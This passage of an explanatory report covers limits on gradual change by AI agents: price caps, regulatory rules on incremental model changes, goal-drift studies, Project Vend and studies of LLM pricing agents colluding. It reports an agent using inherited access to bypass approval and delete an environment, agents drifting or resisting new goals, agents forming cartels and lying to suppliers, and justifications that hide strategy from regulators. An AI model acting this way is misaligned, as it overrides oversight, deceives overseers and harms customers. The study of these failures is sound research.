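| Makes four 2% rises, then four 2% cuts, and repeats | Never acts | Never acts | Never acts |

A cap per step is good at stopping sudden faults, such as a misplaced decimal point, but it is a poor limit on total change, partly because the total depends on how often the agent acts. If the firm switches from weekly to daily pricing and keeps the 2% cap, the agent can raise the price by 15% in a week. A weekly cap would have to be about 0.18%, or less than two cents on this item, to hold the yearly change to 10% on its own. The agent would then need 27 weeks to pass on a 5% rise in costs.

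The cap on total change catches a steady climb early, but it also stops an agent whose price changes are only random. Statistical alarms can be better at telling a trend from noise, though even a random move of 10% may be worth reviewing. If the cap resets each quarter, an agent can raise a price 10% at the end of March and another 10% at the start of April, for a total of 21% in about ten weeks. Comparing each price with the price 13 weeks earlier prevents this, but a rise of 0.7% a week still never triggers the rule, even though it adds up to 44% in a year.

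An absolute range needs no record of past prices, and it stays fixed as the agent changes prices. But a range wide enough to include every legitimate price will also include many bad ones, and the agent can move a price to the edge of the range and keep it there.

None of the three rules catches the repeated swings in the last row, because they all measure how far the price is from a reference point. Adding up every movement regardless of direction would reveal the swings, since the price moves by a total of 104 percentage points over the year but is never more than about 8% from where it began.

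Limits on separate settings can also miss a combined effect. Suppose an agent controls both the price and the size of a packet, and a 10% cap applies to changes in each. If it raises the price by 8% and shrinks the packet by 8%, customers pay 17% more per gram. A firm that cares about the price per gram needs to cap it directly.

### Baselines that move and baselines that go stale

How well a cap limits total change depends on the baseline it is measured from. Suppose the agent has to ask a manager before it raises a price more than 10% above the baseline, and each approved price becomes the new baseline. If the price rises 1% a week, the agent asks in weeks 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50. Each request shows a rise of about 10.5% since the last approval, so it looks much like the one the manager approved before. This is the sorites problem again, with steps of about 10.5% instead of 1%. After five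 approvals, the price ends the year 68% higher, the same as with no cap.

One remedy is to keep the original baseline, so that the request in week 50 would show a rise of 64% since the original review as well as 10.5% since the last approval. A routine approval could let the agent proceed without resetting the original baseline, which would change only after someone had reviewed the total change and the evidence for it.

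A baseline that never moves causes a different problem. Suppose the wholesale cost of the $10 item rises from $7 to $8.50. The 10% cap holds the price at $11, so the margin falls from $3 to $2.50. The agent will also keep asking for permission to go higher, and the manager may stop reading its requests or raise the cap for good. It would be better to review the baseline on a fixed date and whenever something it depends on changes, such as the supplier's price or a growing child's need for insulin.

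Permissions can become outdated too. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, classified 695 publicly reported failures involving AI agents. In 44 of them, authority granted for one purpose had spread to other activities. In December 2025, for example, Amazon's coding agent Kiro was assigned to fix a bug and inherited an engineer's elevated access, which let it skip the two-person approval that changes to live systems normally need. It decided to delete and rebuild the environment, which took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. The access had been reasonable for the engineer, but nobody had reviewed whether the agent should have it.

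### Recalibrated trading algorithms in the EU

So far, the agent's price has moved while the rule it follows has stayed the same. The rule can also change in small steps. Trading firms regularly recalibrate their models, which means refitting the numbers inside them to recent data. Each refit may change a model's orders only slightly.

EU rules require firms to test a trading algorithm before they use it and again after each material change. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates the national financial regulators, addressed smaller changes in its February 2026 *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*. Paragraph 30 tells firms to manage the risk that minor recalibrations "accumulate over time, when uncontrolled or unchecked, into a material change" in the model's output that nobody has tested.

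Paragraph 31 defines a material change as any modification that may alter an algorithm's behaviour, risk profile or compliance. Firms must timestamp, approve and record every such change. ESMA considers it good practice to think about retesting after changes of six kinds:

- the logic that sets price, timing or quantity
- the way the algorithm executes orders, such as how it splits them
- its scope, such as a new market or type of asset
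- risk controls, including alert thresholds
- outside dependencies, such as a data supplier
- machine learning components, including any retraining

Read literally, the definition makes nearly every recalibration material, because firms recalibrate models to alter their behaviour. That leaves little for paragraph 30 to cover. In practice a firm will treat some recalibrations as minor, and must then decide when they add up to a material change. ESMA gives no percentage, period or baseline for that decision. Its briefing is non-binding, although the testing rules behind it are law.

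The reference to the model's output is still useful because it suggests comparing what the model does, not only how far its internal numbers have moved. A firm could feed the same stored market data to the current model and to the last version it fully tested, then compare the orders. If each monthly recalibration raised the average order by 2%, the change from the previous month would always look harmless, but after a year orders would be 27% larger.

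### Medical devices with changes approved in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more detailed answer for medical devices that contain AI. A manufacturer normally needs new authorisation before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. A law passed in December 2022 lets the manufacturer describe planned changes in a predetermined change control plan. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. The plan in effect sets a permitted range for changes to the software itself.

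In its current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), FDA asks for the same three parts as in its December 2024 edition, which explains each part at length.

The first part describes the modifications. The FDA wants a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test, such as retraining a model on new data from the same kind of patient. The manufacturer should state how often it expects to update the device, whether the updates will be the same on every device, and whether software will install them automatically. The FDA suggests limiting how much automatic updates can change.

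The second part, the modification protocol, covers how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release the update. It must set the pass criteria before the test. If a change fails and the manufacturer can't resolve the cause, it records the failure and doesn't make the change. The third part, the impact assessment, weighs the benefits and risks of each change.

Several provisions deal with the accumulation of small changes. FDA recommends testing each newly modified device against both the original device and the last modified version, a comparison that would have helped the pricing manager. In one of its hypothetical examples, a manufacturer wants to retrain software that warns of sudden deterioration in intensive care patients so that it raises fewer false alarms. The manufacturer may do this if the software's sensitivity, the share of real emergencies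 it detects, stays within a set margin of the original device's.

The word "original" matters because small losses can add up. Suppose the device first detects 95% of emergencies, each retraining lowers that rate by one percentage point, and the margin is two points. If each new version is compared only with the previous one, every retraining passes, and after five of them the device detects only 90%. A comparison with the original would reject the third retraining, because the rate would fall to 92%.

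The impact assessment should also explain how each change affects the others and describe their cumulative impact. Separate limits on each setting can't account for these combined effects, as the shrinking packet example showed. Bias in the results can also build up when a manufacturer tests many versions on the same data, because its developers gradually learn what scores well on that data. Under the guidance, the manufacturer should explain how it will prevent this.

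One common way to bring a medical device to market in the US is to show that it is substantially equivalent to an existing device. If the existing device has a change control plan, the law requires the manufacturer to compare the new device with the version from before any changes under the plan. The modified version can become the baseline only after the FDA has cleared it in a later submission.

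In that review, the FDA doesn't intend to reassess changes that a manufacturer made in line with its plan, though it asks for a summary of them and needs to understand how the device now performs. This saves work, and the earlier tests against the original device should already have caught a slow decline. But if the pass criteria for those tests were too loose, the later review might miss the decline.

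Both regulators address changes to the software. An insulin controller could raise a patient's dose a little every week with no change to its code. Because the controller would not have been recalibrated or modified, neither ESMA's kind of test nor a change control plan would catch the increase. An organisation therefore needs one limit for the agent's rule and another for the settings the rule produces.

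### When the agent's aims shift

A language model's behaviour can also change without any change to its software or instructions. Before each decision, the model reads a record of past messages and actions, which grows as it works and can influence what it does. Researchers call an agent's gradual departure from the objective it was given "goal drift".

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured how an agent strays from its assigned goal in a simulated investment firm. A language model managed the portfolio, with one decision period per quarter. Its instructions told it either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it held. The researchers then pushed it towards the other goal with news of successful competitors and emails from unhappy stakeholders, but never directly ordered it to switch. Once the agent had strayed, it also received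 news articles that praised its strategy.

The researchers measured drift from a baseline run in which the same model had the same goal but no pressure. If the agent put 80% of its available money into suitable stocks in the baseline run and 60% under pressure, its drift score was 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2, out of a maximum of 1. Comparing each quarter only with the previous one could have missed a slow change, just as it would with a slowly changing price.

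All four models drifted to some extent over 30 quarters. With a prompt that simply stated the goal, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the goal was profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 when it was low emissions. A more forceful prompt, which told the agent that the stated goal was its only one, reduced drift significantly in every case. The best agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens (word fragments) in the hardest setting.

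Very small scores need some caution because the researchers counted any run that was more faithful than its baseline as zero before averaging, so random variation alone would produce a score slightly above zero. It is unlikely to explain scores as high as 0.93. A larger question is whether all of this counts as drift, since the emails were attempts to change the agent's mind. Other experiments in the same study are closer to drift in the ordinary sense. In these, the agent pursued a temporary goal and then had to return to its main one without being reminded. The longer the temporary phase lasted, the more the agent strayed, which the researchers link to a growing tendency to repeat patterns in the record.

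Newer models resist the pressure much better. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the experiment with models from 2025, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Apart from minor fluctuations, none of them drifted over 30 quarters. GPT-4o-mini, an older model included for comparison, still drifted.

The researchers then let GPT-4o-mini run the portfolio until it had drifted, and gave its full record to a newer model, which took over for ten more quarters. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had not drifted on their own, generally continued the drift and made it worse. Models that reason at length before acting did better, but some recognised the right goal and still failed to pursue it fully. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the right goal, and only GPT-5.1 did so in a harder test with a long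 temporary phase. Results varied considerably between the ten runs, and a smaller experiment in a simulated emergency department suggested that the effect depends heavily on the setting.

This matters when a firm replaces a poor agent with a better model. If the new model starts by reading its predecessor's log, it may treat the old behaviour as normal. It would probably be safer to start it from the original instructions and the approved baseline, with only a short factual account of current holdings or prices, although the researchers didn't test this.

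In the harder test, most models put each quarter's new money into suitable stocks but failed to sell the unsuitable ones they had inherited. If a portfolio begins with $100 in unsuitable stocks and gains $10 of suitable ones each quarter, half of it is still unsuitable after ten quarters, even though every new purchase was correct. Similarly, if someone stops an agent's weekly price rises after a year, the price is still 68% higher. Correcting the agent prevents further changes, but someone still has to decide whether to reverse the earlier ones.

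An agent that sticks to its past behaviour can also be hard to correct. Menon and colleagues had models pursue profit for 15 quarters, then rewrote the instructions to favour low emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to adopt the new goal, while the reasoning version of Claude usually adopted it. A supervisor who changes an agent's instructions should therefore check the agent's next few actions before assuming the change has worked.

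### Project Vend: drift, persuasion or error?

In 2025 the AI company Anthropic, working with the testing company Andon Labs, let its model Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers over the office messaging system. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that the shop lost money for several quite different reasons.

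Some of the losses came from customers talking Claudius into offering discount codes, lowering prices it had already quoted, and giving away items ranging from crisps to a tungsten cube. An employee pointed out that a 25% staff discount made little sense when 99% of its customers were Anthropic staff. Claudius agreed and announced a plan to end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

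Other losses came from simple errors. Claudius invented a payment account and for a time told customers to send money there. It quoted prices for metal cubes without researching them and sold some for less than they had cost. It also passed up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that sold online for $15. These mistakes can be explained without a gradual change in its aims, and a better record of purchase costs would have prevented some of them.

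A third kind of episode is harder to classify. Over two days, Claudius described a conversation with a person who didn't exist, then claimed that it would deliver products in person wearing a blue blazer. It recovered after deciding that it had all been an April Fool's joke. Anthropic doesn't know what triggered this. The episode was certainly a departure from normal behaviour, but it began suddenly and went away.

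Very little of this is clear evidence of drift. A shop that gives too many discounts in both its first and fourth weeks has had the same fault throughout, and Anthropic suspects that training Claude to be helpful made it too willing to please customers. Each discount was a small favour to one person, but nobody had set a limit on the total, so the losses still accumulated.

In the second phase, Anthropic used newer versions of Claude and gave them better tools, such as a display of what each item had cost. It also added a second agent, Seymour Cash, to act as chief executive and restrain Claudius. Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (December 2025) describes a business in which loss-making weeks had largely disappeared.

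Seymour, the manager agent, had a mixed record. After it arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved. But refunds tripled and store credits doubled, both of which meant forgoing revenue entirely. Seymour refused more than 100 requests to treat customers leniently, but approved about eight times as many. Like the firm that capped price and packet size separately, the shop had restricted one form of generosity while others grew. A single weekly budget for discounts, gifts, refunds and credits would have been harder to get around.

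Anthropic points out that the two agents ran on the same model and shared many blind spots, and suspects that the business improved in spite of Seymour. Required procedures helped much more. Claudius had to check prices and delivery times with its research tools before quoting them, which led to higher prices and more realistic delivery estimates. Customers could still fool Claudius. In a vote on a name for the manager agent, it accepted one employee's unsupported claim about how colleagues had voted. It then confused naming the agent with choosing a chief executive and announced that another employee had won the job, so the people running the project had to step in. Anthropic later gave *Wall Street Journal* reporters a version to test, and they also found ways to get free goods.

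People who study such failures don't always separate their causes. Wang and colleagues placed 56 of their 695 incidents in a category for behaviour that drifts over repeated interaction. In one, a three-week trial, a Claude agent running an office vending business set prices to zero, gave away stock and bought a live fish before the business went broke. They describe this as goal drift, but also report that customers repeatedly persuaded the agent to do it. Both descriptions can be true, since the effects of repeated persuasion may persist in the agent's record. The label still matters because a firm that blames drift may restart the agent, and the same customers may then talk the new copy into the same discounts.

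A firm can often tell the causes apart by replaying a decision. It gives the same request to a copy of the agent with the full history and to a fresh copy with only the original instructions. If both offer the bad discount, the fault was there from the start. If only the copy with the history does, the firm can remove the customers' messages from that history and repeat the test. A return to normal prices would suggest that customers had persuaded the agent, while a continued discount would suggest that it is following its own past behaviour. The firm needs to run each version many times because answers vary, and the request must be one that a customer might really make.

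## Algorithmic pricing and collusion that no single price reveals

Replaying a pricing agent's decisions can show whether a mistake comes from its instructions, its customers or its own history, but it shows much less when the problem comes from how agents interact. If two competing shops both let software set their prices, both prices can rise well above the competitive level, even though each agent does what its owner asked and the firms never contact each other.

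A repricing agent collects rivals' prices from their websites or a data supplier, along with its own firm's costs, stock and recent sales. It estimates its sales at various prices, chooses and posts a price within its permitted range, and repeats the cycle minutes or days later. Some agents follow a fixed rule, such as staying one cent below the cheapest rival. Others learn from the profits that followed their earlier prices, and the newest use a language model. According to *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2025), Delta Air Lines has announced that generative AI sets some of its domestic fares.

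The harm builds up slowly because each agent's price is an input to the others. If one agent raises its price by 1% and its rival follows, the next rise starts from a higher level, and each change looks like a reasonable response to a competitor in the logs. The harm requires both agents, since neither firm could keep its price high alone without losing customers to the other. Staff have little reason to investigate, because the first sign of trouble is a better profit margin.

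### Why undercutting pays now and costs later

Economists compare prices with two benchmarks. At the competitive price, or Nash price, neither of two rival firms could raise its current profit by changing only its own price. The monopoly price is what a single owner of both firms would charge to maximise their combined profit. In tacit collusion, rivals keep prices above the competitive level without an agreement, usually because each expects the others to retaliate if it undercuts them.

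Most studies in this field use the same simple market. Two shops each pay $1 per unit, and each week 1,000 shoppers buy from one of them or buy nothing. A shop that charges p has a weight of w = e^((2−p)/0.25) and sells 1,000 · w / (w₁ + w₂ + 1) units, where w₁ and w₂ are the two shops' weights. A price cut therefore wins over some, but not all, of the rival's customers. *Faithful yet Collusive* (Lee and Park, 2026) gives a competitive price of about $1.47 and a monopoly price of about $1.92 for this market. The profits below follow from the formula.

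| Shop A's price | Shop B's price | A's weekly profit | B's weekly profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.47 | $1.47 | $222 | $222 |
| $1.92 | $1.92 | $337 | $337 |
| $1.66 | $1.92 | $410 | $202 |

When both shops charge $1.92, A earns $337 a week. If A cuts its price to $1.66, it earns $410 for one week. Suppose B then drops to $1.47 for good. A can do no better than follow, and it earns $222 in every later week. Let δ be the value that A puts on a dollar of next week's profit compared with a dollar today. A gains nothing by undercutting if δ is at least (410 − 337) / (410 − 222), or about 0.39, and δ is higher than that for almost any real shop.

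The result depends on how quickly B responds. If B takes n weeks to notice the cut, A collects the higher profit for n weeks, and δⁿ, rather than δ, has to reach 0.39. A slow rival therefore makes collusion harder to sustain. Software that checks competitors' prices every few minutes removes most of the gain from undercutting, even if nobody designed it to.

The price of $1.92 reveals very little by itself. If each unit cost about $1.53 instead of $1, $1.92 would be the competitive price.

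### From Q-learning to petrol stations

In 2020, the economists Emilio Calvano, Giacomo Calzolari, Vincenzo Denicolò and Sergio Pastorello showed that simple learning software can learn to set collusive prices. They used Q-learning, in which a program keeps a table with estimates of the long-run profit from each possible price, given the prices both firms charged last time. The program updates the table with the results of each price it tries, and it picks prices at random less and less often. Nobody told the programs to cooperate and they couldn't communicate, but they settled on prices above the competitive level. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other punished it by cutting its own price, and the punishment faded over several periods.

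Many economists doubted that pricing algorithms would learn to collude in real markets. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) summarises their reasons: the algorithms need long and costly training, and competitors can easily exploit them. Q-learners typically need millions of rounds of play, and a million weekly price changes would take about 19,000 years. A firm could train the algorithm in a simulation first, but the result would depend on how well the simulated rival matches the real one.

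The best field evidence comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. In a 2024 study, Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark, Daniel Ershov and Lei Xu inferred which stations used the software from sudden changes in how they set prices, because the data didn't record adoption. Margins rose only where all the local competitors had adopted the software. A 2020 version of the study found that margins started to rise about a year after they had all adopted it. Both findings suggest that the software affected how stations competed. If it had only improved demand forecasts, a station should have gained from it whether or not its competitors used it too.

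### Language models as price setters

A language model needs no special training period, which removes one of the main objections to the Q-learning results. Fish and colleagues gave each of two firms its own agent, originally built on GPT-4, and had the agents set prices for 300 periods in the market that Calvano's group used. Each agent saw all past prices and its own sales, but not the formula linking prices to sales. The researchers told each agent in ordinary language to maximise long-run profit, without mentioning collusion, retaliation or price wars, or revealing that its competitor was also software.

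The agents quickly reached prices above the competitive level. Fish and colleagues compared two sets of instructions that differed only in the last few lines of the opening paragraph. One repeated that long-run profit was what mattered, and the other pointed out that a lower price can increase the quantity sold. Prices were too high with both, but they were higher with the first, and profits came close to what a monopolist would earn. A manager could easily write either version without thinking about competition.

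The researchers also tested whether the agents' written reasoning affected their prices. They reset a run to an earlier point, replaced the agent's reasoning with a passage from another run about avoiding price wars, and let the run continue. Prices then rose substantially. In the paper's August 2026 version, they report that the main results also hold with GPT-5.2, in noisy markets, and when the two firms use different kinds of pricing agent.

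Lee and Park ran a similar experiment on nine models. They scored each model's profit on a scale where 0 is the competitive level ($222 in the example above) and 1 is the monopoly level ($337).

| Model | Score with two sellers | Score with three sellers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 0.36 |
| GPT-5 | 0.56 | 0.27 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.19 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.18 | 0.10 |

The other five models, all small and open, scored below zero, meaning they earned less than they would have under normal competition. The more capable models did more harm to customers. Lee and Park varied only the starting prices and the instructions between runs, but results for the same model still varied a lot. For example, across three runs with three sellers and instructions that stressed profit, Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.41 with a standard deviation of 0.69.

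### When the agents differ

In most of these experiments, every seller uses the same model with the same instructions. Real firms differ, and Keppo and colleagues tested whether collusion persists when sellers do too, using agents that ran on DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model. The researchers made an agent patient or short-sighted by changing the period over which it was instructed to maximise profit, and they gave some agents less access to competitors' past prices.

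| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two short-sighted agents | about 0% |
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| One with more data, one with less | 7% |
| One language model, one Q-learner that keeps learning | 8% |
| One large model, one smaller model | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

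A short-sighted agent makes a poor partner in collusion because it takes the $73 now. An agent that can't see its rival's prices has no basis for deciding when to retaliate. A difference in model size had almost no effect, apparently because the larger model led on price and the smaller one followed.

The result for three sellers is odd because prices rose to 36% above the competitive level, whereas Lee and Park's scores fell by about half when they added a third seller. The studies' different measures may explain part of this. In Lee and Park's market, a third seller lowers the competitive price to $1.37 and raises the monopoly price to $2.00, so the largest possible markup over the competitive price grows from 31% to 46%. But the two studies also used different models, and with so few runs it's hard to say more.

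Keppo and colleagues describe collusion as fragile. That seems fair compared with the 22% case, but customers who overpay by 7% or 10% for years would probably not be reassured. The result also depends on firms continuing to differ. If most sellers in a market buy the same pricing product built on the same model, they will be closer to the 22% case than to the 7% one.

### The dispute over what high prices prove

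Keppo and colleagues argue that high prices harm consumers regardless of the agents' reasoning, and that nobody can reliably look inside these models. On this view, an overseer should measure only prices.

Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, disagree. A cartel lasts only if its members punish any that cheat, but prices can be high without such punishment. One untrained model in their study, the very small Qwen3-0.6B, overcharged only because it was bad at setting prices. It priced so far above the monopoly level that its profit was 13% of the competitive amount. When the researchers restated all prices in a currency unit ten times smaller, which shouldn't matter to a sensible seller, six of seven untrained setups changed how far above the competitive level they priced. Those agents seem to have responded to the size of the numbers in their prompt as well as to the market.

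To test for enforcement directly, Tran and Yu copy a running market, including the agents' histories and all future random draws. In the copy, they force one agent to cut its price for one period. Any later difference between the two markets must come from that cut or from some randomness in how the models run. If both firms charge $1.81 and the forced cut lowers one firm's price to $1.63, a rival that fully matches the cut will also charge $1.63 in the next period.

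Even a firm that cares only about this week's profit would match 29% to 44% of a rival's price cut. This is one reason why prices that move together are weak evidence of collusion. A short-sighted version of one open model, which had no incentive to avoid punishment, produced the same kind of correlation that Fish and colleagues had interpreted as consistent with reward and punishment.

Two pairs of agents learned different pricing strategies, but nobody could tell the pairs apart from their prices. The researchers trained copies of Qwen3-0.6B by reinforcement learning against different scripted rivals. One rival copied the agent's last price and so would match any cut, which taught the agent to keep its price high. The other rival kept undercutting, and the agent learned to match its cuts. The researchers then paired each trained agent with a copy of itself. In both pairs, the agents charged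 $2.00, twice their cost, and earned about 1.5 times the competitive profit.

| Agent's training rival | Pair's price | Response to a 10% cut | Gain or loss to the shop that cuts, in periods of competitive profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied its last price | $2.00 | None | +0.39 |
| Kept undercutting it | $2.00 | Matched in full | −0.18 |

In the first pair, either shop could have taken the other's customers at any time but never tried. In the second, cutting the price did lose a shop money, but the enforcement was weak. It appeared in four of nine training runs, and cuts of 5% or less were still profitable. No language model learned the more effective strategy, a deliberate price war, unless the researchers forced examples of it into training.

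Among the untrained pricing agents Tran and Yu tested, only GPT-5.2 punished undercutting, matching a 10% price cut almost exactly. It reached cartel-like prices in just two of eight sessions, and its average profit was not clearly above the competitive level. This seems to conflict with Fish and colleagues' report that their findings hold for the same model. However, Tran and Yu ran shorter sessions and used only one of the two sets of instructions. Prices were still falling at period 100 in two sessions, and eight sessions are too few to resolve the discrepancy.

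The two sides are partly answering different questions. One is whether customers pay too much, which depends on the price, and the other is what to do about it, which depends on why the price is high. If nobody is enforcing the high price, one new competitor or one agent that experiments more may bring it down. But if the existing agents punish price cuts, a new competitor would soon learn to keep its price high too.

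### Trading agents that learn not to compete

The same question comes up in financial markets. In Tran and Yu's trading simulation, two traders know an asset's true value and place orders alongside others who trade at random. A larger order earns more but moves the price against the trader. If both place smaller orders, each earns up to an eighth more than under competition, at the expense of the people they trade with.

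Q-learning traders moved 86% of the way from competitive trading to cartel trading. When the researchers forced one trader to order more, the other didn't react and the larger order paid off, so the pattern looked like collusion but wasn't enforced by punishment. A trader trained to optimize only for the current period restricted its orders even more, although future punishment couldn't influence it.

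Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji had earlier described the cause as over-pruning. When random trades around a large order make it lose money, the learning algorithm lowers its estimate of that order's value, stops placing it, and never learns that it is profitable on average. Two algorithms with the same bias will both trade too cautiously for as long as they run. Tran and Yu removed the effect by also updating the estimates for orders the algorithm had not placed. A developer can therefore fix this fault in the software, even though a regulator would find no conspiracy behind it.

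When random trading was very light, the second trader responded to a larger order, but too weakly to make that order unprofitable. None of the language models that traded without special instructions punished a rival or earned more than the competitive profit. GPT-5.5 traded almost exactly at the competitive level.

### Logging, one revision or a veto

In *Oversight is Not Compliance*, Anto and Vazquez compared three ways to oversee agents that might overcharge in a repeated market with two sellers. Passive logging only recorded what the agent did, one-shot revision gave it one chance to change its price, and a hard veto blocked the price. They tested each with Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-Chat V3 and GPT-5.4 mini.

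On average, the veto lowered the index of supracompetitive pricing by 0.89 and the revision by 0.46. A firm that saw only those averages would choose the veto, even for models where that would be a mistake.

| Model | Effect of oversight on its prices | How its notes treated the regulator's limit |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Veto brought them to the competitive level | As something it had discovered about the market |
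| DeepSeek-Chat V3 | Revision took them past the competitive level | As a target to overshoot |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Stayed too high under all three | As a wall to stay just below |

GPT-5.4 mini's behaviour shows a familiar weakness of an absolute range, which is that an agent can go to the edge and stay there. A veto helps against such an agent only if the limit is close to the competitive price. The researchers can calculate that price from the formula in their simulation, but a manager setting a limit for a real shop would have to estimate it. If the limit is 20% too high, this kind of agent will probably overcharge by nearly 20% without triggering a veto.

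DeepSeek's response is not obviously a success either. A price below the competitive level helps customers in the short term, but it may lose the firm money or drive out a smaller rival.

Anto and Vazquez also compared three places where an agent might reveal its strategy: its private notes, the justification it gave the regulator, and a structured form in which it had to declare what it was doing. They use the term "cosmetic compliance" for cases where the agent's notes clearly showed strategic reasoning but its justification omitted it. In other cases, the strategy wasn't clear even from the notes. The form was the most informative of the three, but none was reliable. This suggests that an overseer should ask for a specific declaration instead of relying on whatever explanation the agent volunteers, and still check that declaration against the prices.

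An organisation could also tell its agents not to collude, but the evidence on whether this works is mixed. Keppo and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini responded to such an instruction. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements*, a position paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, reports that DeepSeek-R1 agents kept colluding tacitly despite being told not to. The paper argues that agents should have to pass a behavioural test before they make decisions that affect markets. The instruction is easy to add, but an organisation would need to measure whether it works with the model it uses.

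### Reading the agents' reasoning

Language models usually write out their reasoning before they choose a price, so a regulator might hope to find collusion by reading it. Lee and Park examined this idea by comparing what each agent wrote with what it did. They extracted the factors that the agent claimed to consider, such as a competitor's last price, and used statistical tests on the price history to find which factors its prices actually followed. They also checked whether an agent that wrote about competing or cooperating priced accordingly.

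Across the nine models, there was no significant relationship between how much a model colluded and how accurate its reasoning was. If colluding agents had been hiding what they were doing, the most collusive ones should have been the least accurate. GPT-5 gave the most accurate account of which factors affected its prices, but it still kept them above the competitive level with two sellers and with three. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the most collusive model, described the factors behind its own prices poorly but was open about its intention to cooperate.

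The paper's title makes a stronger claim, that such monitoring "cannot detect" collusion. Lee and Park measured whether the reasoning matched the behaviour, and they acknowledge that a regulator could have recognised Sonnet's cooperation from the text alone. Their evidence is strongest against a monitor that looks for dishonesty, because it will miss a harmful strategy that is described honestly.

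Reading for threats has the opposite problem. Tran and Yu found that GPT-5.2 mentioned price wars or retaliation in 46% of its responses and open models did so in up to 16%, but only GPT-5.2 retaliated. A monitor that flagged every mention of a price war would also flag several agents that never fought one. More worryingly, the position paper on certification reports that researchers could steer DeepSeek-R1's reasoning towards extreme collusion or strong competition, and another language model that read the text couldn't distinguish the two.

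Fish and colleagues' experiment showed that changing the agent's reasoning changes the price, so the reasoning still carries information about what the agent will do. Overseers can use it to decide what to test, but the tests must measure prices.

### Open price-fixing in Vending-Bench Arena

In the experiments so far, agents could usually influence each other only through prices. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model runs a simulated vending machine business for a year and is scored on its final bank balance. In the Arena version, several models each run a machine at the same location and can also send each other messages. Some of them have responded by fixing prices, which goes well beyond tacit collusion.

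Claude Opus 4.6 formed a cartel in the Arena, and the price of bottled water rose to $3, according to Futurism. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that by May 2026 the newer Opus 4.8 still joined cartels, but less than its predecessors. The improvement didn't carry over to Claude Fable 5. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that it was the only model to propose collusion when it competed against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and that it formed cartels in nine of 12 runs of the company's other business simulations.

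In a set of games in July 2026, models quickly broke some of these agreements. All the models were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle, and GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15. When the others agreed, it immediately lowered its own price to $2.14 (Reece, 2026, quoting TechCrunch). The one-cent cut gave up less than 2% of its margin on each bottle and gave it the lowest price in the building. In the same tests, Claude Opus 5 broke 11 truces, GPT two and Kimi K3 one, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. Opus 5 had noted at one point that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main US competition law, but later moved towards similar schemes.

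Customers may get fairly good prices when cartel members keep undercutting the price they agreed on, but only by luck. An agent that learned to punish one-cent cuts would make the agreement hold.

Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 5 had proposed or joined cartels in all six of its Arena games, but that none of the three newer models colluded in their four. Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it each time. GPT-6 Sol won three of the four games, with an average final balance of $10,530, compared with $8,094 for Opus 5.5 and $7,930 for Grok 4.7.

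These results are tentative because there were only four games, and Opus 5.5 faced rivals that weren't colluding either, so it may have received fewer tempting offers than Opus 5 did. All three models also lied to suppliers. Opus 5.5 once multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that these were its old distributor's prices. A firm that tested only for price-fixing would have found no problem with Opus 5.5.

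Across successive versions of the same company's models, collusion increased and then disappeared. A firm that upgrades its pricing agent can't assume the old test results still apply.

### What the law prohibits

Competition law in the US, the EU and the UK targets coordination between firms, and a high price alone doesn't violate it. In the US, section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. SCOCAblog's *The limits of competition regulation in an AI-driven market* explains that tacit collusion, in which firms knowingly act in parallel without an agreement, is generally lawful. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union and Chapter I of the UK's Competition Act 1998 also cover "concerted practices", a form of coordination that needs no formal agreement, but they still allow a firm to observe its rivals' public prices and adapt to them.

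Price fixing that people have agreed on is just as illegal when software carries it out. In 2016 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority fined Trod, an online seller of posters, £163,371 for agreeing with a rival, GB eye, that they wouldn't undercut each other on Amazon's UK site. The two firms used repricing software to carry out the agreement.

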